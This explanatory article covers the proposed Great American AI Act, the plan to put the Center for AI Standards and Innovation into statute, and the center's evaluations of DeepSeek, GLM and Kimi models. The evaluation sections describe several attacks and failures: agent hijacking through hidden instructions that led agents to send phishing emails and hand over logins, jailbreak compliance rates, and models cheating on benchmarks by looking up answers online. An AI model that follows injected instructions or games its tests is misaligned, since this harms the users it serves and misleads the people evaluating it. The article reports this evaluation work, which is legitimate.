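# The Great American AI Act and the plan to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law

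## The January 2026 announcement

The Great American AI Act is a planned US federal law on artificial intelligence. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced it on 14 January 2026. The only purpose he stated then was to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law. CAISI, which has no statute of its own, is a government office that tests advanced AI models and supports voluntary standards for them. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

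On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much broader text. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presents it as a federal framework for governing AI. Two separate bills followed. H.R. 9363, which covers only the center, cleared the House Science Committee in June, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In July, Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act, which covers the most advanced models, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

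CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST works on measurement and technical standards. It is not a regulator, so it does not license products or fine companies. Its main work on AI before the center existed was the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations managing the risks of their AI systems. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper, explains that Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 but that nobody has to follow it. CAISI also relies on voluntary cooperation. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the office in 2025, he told it to make voluntary agreements with AI companies.

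### The hearing of 14 January

Obernolte made his announcement at a hearing of the House Science Committee's Research and Technology Subcommittee. The committee's page *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) gives the title as "Advancing America's AI Action Plan", though some press captions have "Assessing" instead. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and President Trump's chief science adviser. Kratsios also co-wrote the AI Action Plan, the strategy the White House published in July 2025.

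Obernolte announced the Great American AI Act in half a sentence of his prepared text, *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*. He first recalled the House AI Task Force, which he had led with the Democrat Ted Lieu and which made 89 recommendations in December 2024. He then named two bills that would act on them. The CREATE AI Act would codify the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. The "forthcoming Great American AI Act" would "formalize" CAISI. The second bill is less closely tied to the task force's work, because by Obernolte's account the task force had asked Congress to codify the research resource but had asked only for stronger science on evaluation and standards.

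Obernolte argued for a statute later, during questions, according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), a lightly edited record of the whole session published on the website Tech Policy Press. He pointed out that the Biden administration had the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration has CAISI, with many of the same functions. He called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand new agency" when the mission is long-term and needs continuity.

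Under the Trump administration, Lutnick changed the existing institute's name and responsibilities rather than creating a new agency. The office's main weakness was that he could do this on his own authority, so a later secretary could change it again, or close it, without asking Congress.

Obernolte spoke as chairman of the subcommittee. Brian Babin of Texas chairs the full House Science Committee, as its official roster, *Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, confirms. The trade publication MeriTalk mistakenly called Obernolte the full committee's chairman in its January report, while McKenzie (2026), in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*, gave his title correctly. The difference matters a little because a subcommittee chairman can hold a hearing and write a bill, but the chairman of the full committee largely controls when that committee votes on one. Babin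 told the January hearing that he hoped to advance AI legislation "in the coming weeks". The committee voted in June, and Babin referred back to the hearing in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*.

Obernolte also sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee. In April 2026, House Republicans elected him their policy chair, a party post (McCarthy and Hill, 2026, *House Republicans tap Obernolte for policy role*).

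### The "regulatory toolbox"

The proposal reflected Obernolte's opposition to a single AI regulator. He favors a sectoral approach, in which each existing agency handles AI within its own field. Kratsios holds the same view. At the hearing, he said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should continue to regulate medical diagnostics that use AI, and the Federal Aviation Administration should continue to regulate drones. He cited the European Union's AI Act as an example of the mistake to avoid, a single set of rules for every use.

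Obernolte gave his own reasons a few weeks later, at a Washington policy summit that MeriTalk covered. He said the same model might be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker and harmless in a video game. On this view, the risk depends on how people use a model, so the agency that understands the use should write the rule. He added that the FDA had already issued thousands of permits for AI in medical devices.

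Under this approach, dozens of agencies would each need people who know how to test an AI model, and such people are scarce and expensive. CAISI would therefore develop test methods, technical standards and expertise, and provide them to the sectoral agencies as what Obernolte called a "regulatory toolbox", so that no agency has to "reinvent the wheel". In the pacemaker case, CAISI would work out how to measure a model's reliability, and the FDA would decide how reliable a pacemaker has to be.

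The toolbox argument is a good one for part of what CAISI does, but it fits the rest less well. Lutnick had also told the center to evaluate models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, which are not confined to one industry with one regulator. A model that helps somebody write malicious software does so whether its developer sold it to hospitals or to game studios. Obernolte plainly valued this work too, since he praised the center's report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in his opening statement. But the toolbox argument does not explain why a standards office should do this work, or who should act on the results.

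Obernolte's plan also included preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which he raised with Kratsios at the hearing before he got to CAISI. He said the federal government should "go first" and define which matters it reserves for itself, leaving the states free to regulate the rest. In February he went further and said that preemption and federal rules had to come "in the same piece of legislation", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026). That tied a fairly uncontroversial office to one of the most disputed questions in AI policy. In 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

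### What Kratsios answered

Obernolte asked Kratsios whether Congress should codify the center as part of the national AI strategy. Kratsios did not answer yes or no. He called CAISI "a very important part of the larger AI agenda" and credited the administration with turning a safety institute into one for standards and innovation. He said the center should concentrate on what NIST is "really good at", its long-standing work on standards.

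MeriTalk reported Kratsios's answer as agreement that codifying CAISI was an important part of the agenda. In the transcript, he uses those words to describe the center itself and does not answer the question about a statute. He spoke favorably of the center, which is some evidence that he would not have opposed a bill but is not an endorsement of one. His written testimony, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), mentions neither CAISI nor NIST.

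Kratsios was more specific about the center's priorities later in the session, when Representative Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, asked him about standard documents for AI evaluations, which she compared to nutrition labels. He replied that there was an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating "a small handful of frontier models", meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. He argued that most businesses will use smaller models, adapted to one task with data that the large developers never had. In his view, NIST would do more good by developing the science of measuring models, so that a bank or a hospital could evaluate any model it planned to install.

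That is close to Obernolte's toolbox. The two men disagreed about evaluating the frontier models themselves, which Obernolte had called "critical work" in his opening statement. Kratsios's position is also hard to reconcile with the AI Action Plan he helped write, which puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, though he may have been objecting only to how much of CAISI's work this takes up. He was similarly reluctant when Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked about recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that build more capable successors. Kratsios favored federal research on the subject but warned against regulating "hypothetical harms".

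His emphasis had shifted by July 2026. At another hearing, he told Obernolte that CAISI could use more resources and spoke of recruiting experts to test and evaluate models, as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

### What codifying an office changes

Codifying an office means establishing in statute what so far exists only by executive decision. A commerce secretary can then no longer lawfully abolish the office or drop its assigned duties without another law. A new administration inherits both the office and its duties. This is the main benefit for Obernolte, who wants continuity from one president to the next.

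Codification alone does not give an office new powers. If Congress wrote CAISI into law exactly as it stood in January 2026, AI companies would still be free to refuse its tests. A statute also cannot guarantee that an administration will carry out its purpose with any energy, as a case raised at the January hearing shows. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, described a semiconductor manufacturing institute in her district. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress had directed the Commerce Department to establish such an institute. The department held a competition lasting several years, and the winner attracted more than 120 partners from industry and universities. In December 2025 the administration canceled the $285 million award, saying the award did not meet the administration's priorities. Kratsios said he did not know the details.

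The case shows how much discretion the executive keeps after Congress has given an instruction, although canceling an award to an outside body is not the same as closing a government office. The executive has similar discretion over staffing, because a law that merely names an office does not set how many people work there. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told Kratsios that NIST had fired more than 400 employees.

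Funding the center requires a separate law. An authorization permits spending up to a stated sum, and an appropriation provides the actual dollars, normally for one year at a time. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, according to FedScoop, although it had no statute of its own. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year, but passing it would not change the center's funding until an appropriation followed. The president proposes a budget, but Congress sets the amounts. For 2026 the White House had asked for a 28 percent cut to NIST, and McKenzie reported in January that Congress was heading for roughly level funding.

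Congress can also include a sunset clause, which ends a law, or part of it, on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. MeriTalk wrote in January that Obernolte's bill would make the center's work "permanent", but the June draft would end the center's authority after three years, and the committee's version of H.R. 9363 would end it after five. Sponsors sometimes accept such a clause to win over doubtful colleagues, or because they expect the technology to change faster than the law. The office's supporters then have to assemble a majority again to renew its authority.

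### From a draft to a law

A discussion draft is bill text that its sponsors publish for comment. It has no number or legal standing, and no committee can vote on it. The formal process starts when a member introduces the bill. In the House, it then receives a number beginning with "H.R.", and the Speaker refers it to one or more committees according to subject. A bill on NIST goes to the Science Committee, but one that also displaces state laws will interest other committees, whose chairmen may raise their own objections.

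The committee may then hold a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full House. The sponsor often begins by offering a substitute, a new text that replaces the entire bill, and members amend that. In the June markup of H.R. 9363, Whitesides returned to the subject of his January question with an amendment directing CAISI to assess trends in autonomous AI research. The House Science Committee adopted it by voice vote, according to the committee's record of the session.

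If the committee approves the bill, House leadership decides whether it reaches the floor, where a simple majority passes it. The Senate has to pass the same text. Most bills there need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, more than either party held in 2026. In February, Obernolte cited that number as the reason any substantial AI law would have to be bipartisan. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, he tried for months to get a Democrat to sign on before negotiating the June draft with Trahan. Once both chambers have passed the bill, the president signs or vetoes it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

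All of this has to happen before the two-year Congress in which Obernolte made his announcement ends in early January 2027. Any bill still unfinished then lapses, even if it had support in committee. The CREATE AI Act lapsed this way after the Science Committee passed it in 2024. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, and the committee approved it again in June 2026, by 29 votes to 0. In 2024 the committee also passed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorized a center much like CAISI, but that bill never became law.

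## 2023 to 2025: a federal AI center without a statute

### How the institute began

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department new duties. Two days later the department announced that NIST would set up a US AI Safety Institute to help carry them out. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain that week for the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies, and the British government was launching its own safety institute.

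The Department of Commerce set up the institute inside NIST to carry out tasks that came from the president. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) said the institute would "support the responsibilities" that the order had assigned to Commerce. That wording is looser than the account journalists often give, which is that the order itself created the institute, as NOTUS wrote in *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. NIST's AI work already had a basis in law, because a section of the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act covers its AI research and the Risk Management Framework, but no law mentioned the institute.

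The institute was to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers test environments for studying emerging risks. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also lists work on algorithmic discrimination and privacy. The department wanted the institute to focus particularly on the most advanced models and to cooperate with similar institutes in allied countries.

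Sources give different founding dates for the institute. MeriTalk gives 2023, while FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives "late 2024". Some confusion is understandable, because the department announced the institute well before anyone was running it. Early in 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in the Biden White House, as the first director. Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on the Risk Management Framework at NIST, became chief technology officer. Even then, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* states that the institute "will be established" and, two sentences later, that it "was established".

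The institute was announced in November 2023 and started work over the following months. Congress provided $10 million in March 2024. "Late 2024" is therefore too late for either the announcement or the start of work. By December 2024, NIST had already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on AI safety and formed a consortium of companies and universities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024).

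When she was appointed, Kelly said she hoped to build "a long-term asset for the country" and that her first priority was to carry out the tasks in Biden's order. The next president could withdraw that order on their own authority.

### Two bills to write it into law

Members of both chambers tried to give the institute a basis in statute in 2024. In April, Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, S. 4178. In September, Obernolte introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, H.R. 9497, with Ted Lieu and the two senior members of the House Science Committee, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren.

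The Senate committee later replaced the original text of its bill with a substitute. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compared that substitute with Obernolte's bill clause by clause in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024). The main differences were these:

| | House bill (H.R. 9497) | Senate substitute (S. 4178) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
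| Deadline for setting it up | None | 90 days after enactment |
| Head | The director of NIST or a designee | Not specified |
| Authorized money | $10 million, for fiscal year 2025 only | None |
| Experts under a special hiring authority | Up to 15, until 2029 | Up to 30, until 2035 |
| End date | The whole section, after six years | The testbed program, after seven years |

Obernolte's bill would have had NIST establish a center with much the same work as the AI Safety Institute. It did not mention the institute, which left NIST to decide what became of it. The new center could have evaluated and benchmarked AI systems, researched how to measure their reliability and security, and advised other agencies on managing risk. It could not have compelled anything, since the bill gave NIST no new enforcement powers and left companies free to withhold their data.

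Another clause barred every federal, state, local and tribal agency from using what a company told NIST under the bill to regulate that company. The Future of Life Institute called this "highly risky". If a developer showed the center evidence that its model could help someone make a weapon, no regulator could use that evidence to act against the developer. Sharing was voluntary, and a company has little reason to volunteer information that a regulator might use against it, so voluntary testing probably requires some protection of this kind. But Obernolte's version was about as broad as it could be and had no exception for emergencies.

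The Senate bill was more ambitious. NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would have run a shared program of testbeds, which are facilities for repeatable tests of AI systems. The agencies would have looked for autonomous hacking abilities and for threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, among other things, and developers of general-purpose models could have volunteered for testing. In committee, Young added a foundation that could take private donations to support NIST. An amendment from Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, would have stopped federal agencies from promoting certain ideas about AI, for example that developers should design it to be equitable. Another, from Ted Budd of North Carolina, would have kept China out of the bill's international alliances until it complied with its trade commitments.

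The Future of Life Institute treated the hiring figures as limits on the new body's whole staff, and called even 30 people "extremely restrictive". That looks like a misreading, because the figures belong to an authority that lets NIST hire critical technical experts outside the normal process. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) explains that the House bill would have extended that authority from 2027 to 2029. Ordinary hiring was separate, and the original Senate text let the director hire as many full-time employees as seemed appropriate. Neither bill guaranteed the money to pay them.

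NOTUS described the bills as an attempt to make the institute "permanent", and MeriTalk used the same word for Obernolte's plan in 2026. His 2024 bill also had a sunset clause. If it had become law that December, the center's authority would have expired at the end of 2030.

### Why both bills died

Industry wanted the legislation. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the bill's endorsers. In October, Microsoft and IBM joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in a letter urging Congress to codify the work at NIST before the end of the year. The House committee had approved Obernolte's bill by voice vote on 11 September, two days after he introduced it. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Lucas assuring members that the nine AI bills considered that day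 "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements".

By November, Congress had little time left for separate votes, so the sponsors looked for a larger bill to attach theirs to. The best candidate was the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. Obernolte told NOTUS that he was "very optimistic" and "highly confident" that at least part of his bill would move. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer were also negotiating a package of AI measures to attach to a larger bill.

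The defense bill came out on 7 December without the package, as Axios reported in *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). It did provide for an AI Security Center inside the National Security Agency. Congress was evidently willing to put an AI office into law, at least for national security.

Schumer said that after the elections, Senate Republicans had abandoned more than a year of work. According to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), a few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, had kept several AI bills out of must-pass legislation. Cruz saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. In committee he had tried to replace the whole Senate bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar, but no other senator had supported him. But the election had given him more influence, since he was about to take over the Commerce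 Committee.

Young said nobody had ever offered a "substantive objection" to the policy, but Cruz had. Cruz's objection to the text was weak, because the Senate bill gave the institute no enforcement authority and the standards were voluntary. His political objection was stronger. Biden had set up the institute as part of an AI policy that Republicans had just campaigned against, and a statute would have carried that part of it into the next administration. Young seems to have understood this, since he offered to "call it something else" when he reintroduced the bill.

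Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House AI task force, gave NOTUS a different explanation: Republicans would not sign on to anything that might cost money or look like regulation. He added that a bill without more money was "just noise". Obernolte's bill authorized $10 million, but only for a fiscal year that had already begun, so Foster was probably right that it would have changed little in the institute's finances. Cost is still a poor explanation for the bill's failure, because the sum was so small and the Senate version authorized no money for the institute.

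On 18 December Congress passed the defense bill. Its AI provisions were the first of that Congress and probably the last, according to the law firm Mintz's analysis, *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). The same day, Cantwell formally reported her bill to the full Senate, where it became number 725 on the calendar, and CBO sent the House committee its cost estimate for Obernolte's bill. Neither bill reached a floor vote in the roughly two weeks that remained, and both lapsed when the new Congress began in January.

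### What the House task force recommended

The House AI task force published its report on 17 December, one day before the defense bill passed. The report is 273 pages long (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, 2025). Obernolte, who chaired the task force, had told NOTUS a few weeks earlier that writing the institute into law was one of his main priorities.

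By his own later summary, the report did not go that far, and on AI evaluation it called only for better science. One source had told Axios that the report would name no bills, although Representative Anna Eshoo said her CREATE AI Act appeared throughout. Whatever the reason for the omission, the report is better evidence of bipartisan support for the work than for a statute protecting this office.

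### The change of administration

As he had promised, Donald Trump repealed Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had set out the tasks that the institute existed to perform. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, was also leaving for a nonprofit.

Before the inauguration, the policy researcher Dean Ball told Bloomberg Government that many Republicans disliked "the AI safety movement" because they saw it as a progressive cause or another attempt at censorship by big technology companies. But he also said that NIST had many admirers in both parties. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who had signed on to the Senate bill, gave a reason for keeping the office. He told NOTUS that the government could not afford to have every agency hire its own AI experts, and that placing them at NIST would let all the agencies use them. Obernolte's case for a "regulatory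 toolbox" uses the same reasoning.

The institute survived the repeal of the order because NIST could also house an AI office under its general powers. The Commerce Department could therefore keep the institute open or close it as it chose.

Instead, Lutnick renamed it, announcing the change on 3 June 2025 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had operated under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The office, however, could not require any company to follow its standards.

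The center's mission changed along with its name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's text, the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old title. The new list of tasks omits authenticating AI-generated content, which had been a task in 2023. Evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told the center to assess the capabilities of American and rival AI systems, find out who was adopting foreign ones, and examine adversaries' models for backdoors and covert influence.

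The center's foreign role also changed. In 2023 the department wanted the institute to align its work with that of its counterparts abroad, but it later gave CAISI the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The center remained inside NIST, which repeated the point in a presentation to its advisory committee that month (NIST, 2025). It still wrote guidelines and helped industry develop voluntary standards. Its access to unreleased commercial models still depended on agreements that companies could refuse.

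Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie is more accurate about the testing of advanced models, since someone who measured whether a model could help with a cyberattack could have kept nearly the same job. Carvao has the better case about the office's overall purpose, because so much of the new list is about foreign rivals.

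The new name had a precedent in Obernolte's 2024 bill, which had Democratic cosponsors. That bill also left "safety" out of the center's name, but it kept safety among the center's purposes. Lutnick's list of the center's tasks did not include it.

### The AI Action Plan's assignments

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan gave the center more tasks, across several parts of the administration's strategy. IFP, a Washington think tank, later sorted these tasks and Lutnick's instructions into four groups.

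- **Expertise:** CAISI would help bring leading AI researchers into government, through direct hiring and through events such as hackathons, and would work with outside research on understanding and controlling AI systems.
- **Evaluations and standards:** It would develop tests for national security risks and guidance that other agencies could use when deciding whether to adopt a model.
- **Monitoring:** It would keep running those tests on new American and foreign models, checking Chinese systems for propaganda as well as backdoors. It would also follow the adoption of AI abroad and work with the intelligence agencies.
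- **Sharing results:** It would bring government and industry together, represent American interests in international standards bodies, and help the Department of Homeland Security set up a center where operators of critical infrastructure could report AI-enabled attacks.

This was a large portfolio for a small office. IFP estimated that doing all of it properly would cost $84 million a year. As IFP points out, the plan's tasks are recommendations, worded with "should" rather than "shall", so an agency that neglected its part would break no law. A later president could drop the plan as easily as Trump had dropped Biden's order.

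### What a statute would have changed

In 2025 no statute set the center's name or purposes, so Lutnick could rename it on his own authority and rewrite its whole mission in a press release. The failed House bill would have prevented this by putting the name and purposes, including safety, into law. He would still have had a good deal of freedom over the daily work, because the bill listed activities that the center "may" carry out. A secretary who wanted more testing of Chinese models and less research on other subjects could probably have arranged it.

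The bill would also have given the center some protection by requiring NIST to establish it. But that duty would have been "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress could still have closed the center in practice by withholding money.

The bill was weakest on funding. Its single year of authorization would have ended in September 2025, leaving the center established in law but without an authorized budget for its remaining five years. Congress could still have appropriated money, as it did for the center without a statute. The center also relied on less regular sources, including a $10 million loan for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. The loan predated both the renaming and the Action Plan, and its stated purpose was to help federal agencies evaluate AI models and manage the risks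 of using them.

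## What the center evaluates and how the government has used it

The center is mostly known for testing AI models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It publishes few of the results. On NIST's list of the center's work, every assessment of a named model since the 2025 renaming concerns a Chinese developer. The earliest of these compared DeepSeek's models with American ones.

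### The DeepSeek comparison

NIST published the comparison on 30 September 2025, according to its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

The testers used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and the center had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance in fields such as mathematics, programming and hacking. The September release gives only summary figures for these, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, includes scores for most of the same models. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

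| Benchmark | Field | Best US model | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 54.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 89.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 77.6 |

On the hacking tasks, DeepSeek's best model solved little more than half as many as the best American model. On general knowledge, the two were about one point apart. Lutnick said the report showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind", which is a fair description of the hacking results but overstates the gap in general knowledge. The comparison also slightly favors the American side, because each row uses the better of two American models but only one DeepSeek model.

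NIST states in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the figure it gives covers only one American model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini, which cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results.

The center's security tests covered agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as reading and answering somebody's email. A NIST post describes hijacking as hiding instructions in material the agent will read, to make it do what the attacker wants. The center tested this in a simulated environment and counted how often each agent followed the hidden instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the leading American models. Hijacked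 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. NIST's summary gives the ratio but not the two rates, so readers can't tell from it whether DeepSeek's agents were hijacked often or rarely.

The testers also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. When they used a common jailbreak on openly malicious requests, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them, and the American models complied with 8 percent.

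To measure censorship, the center asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. It counted how many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives appeared in the answers. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American models did. This is a sound test for party propaganda, but it can't detect a slant on other countries because all the questions are about China.

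Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The center was more careful in its own text, calling the results preliminary and saying that including a model did not amount to endorsing it, as MeriTalk reported. The key findings leave out backdoors, or hidden ways of making a model misbehave, although Lutnick had also told the center to look for them.

Another weakness of benchmark scores is that models sometimes cheat, which the center later documented in its own logs. NIST found models searching the internet for answers to Cybench's hacking challenges and, on coding tests, looking up newer versions of the code they were meant to repair. Cheating accounted for at least 0.3 percent of the Cybench logs with a successful solution, far too little to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

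### Chinese models in 2026

In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking the competition between the United States and China as one of the center's five areas of focus. The next large evaluation, published on 1 May, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that anybody can download and run. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

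To get that figure, the center used item response theory, a method borrowed from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model *i* has a capability θ*i*, and every task *j* has a difficulty δ*j*. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ*i* − δ*j*), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The center estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the record of which models solved which tasks. It then converts the capabilities to a scale on which a gain of 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task.

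V4 scored 800 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That gap implies that GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that V4 had an even chance of solving. The center found that V4 performed at about the level of GPT-5, an American model released eight months earlier.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 had matched American models that were only two months old. The disagreement is mostly about which tests to count. On PortBench, a programming test that the center keeps private, V4 scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78, and on a partly private test of abstract reasoning it scored 46 against 79. Private tests are harder to prepare for because developers can't train their models on the questions. The center also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's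 published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

That makes the center's estimate the more believable of the two, but the "eight months" figure still depends on the center's decision to give five fields equal weight. In mathematics, V4 was within about three points of GPT-5.5 on every test in the published table, so someone who used it mainly for mathematics would have seen hardly any lag.

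The 2025 cost finding did not hold for the new model, V4. It was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The center deserves credit for publishing this under a secretary who had celebrated the opposite result seven months earlier.

The center next evaluated GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, though NIST (2026) gives 17 July as the publication date. In the assessment, the center called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. It matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking.

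GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had. The center tried 31 publicly known attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. That result offers only limited reassurance, since NIST had argued that testers should design attacks for the particular system, as real attackers do. The center therefore also used software that kept inventing new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

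GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse depended heavily on how the testers phrased the request. It refused most of the 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but none of the 10 tasks that involved building software exploits, in which the testers didn't say they meant any harm. The center also pointed out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, the center and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It came out before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights.

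In one test, the model had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 had scored about 21 percent on the same benchmark in the center's own report, so differences of two or three points probably mean little.

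In another test, Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but in one attempt out of ten it finished the whole attack. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access. They also noted that nobody was defending the simulated network and that its designers had built in a route for the attacker.

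NIST's list of the center's work also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

### What developers agree to

The center can evaluate Chinese open-weight models without an agreement because it can download them and run them on its own servers. It depends on developers for access to unreleased American models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that the center later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026.

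The agreements let the center test models before and after release. NIST's announcement doesn't specify a number of days for either. Developers frequently provide versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, because the center can learn little about a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to discuss hacking. For the GLM-5.2 report, the center tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the companies' outer layer of filters switched off, access that ordinary customers don't get.

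Specialists from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group the center convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

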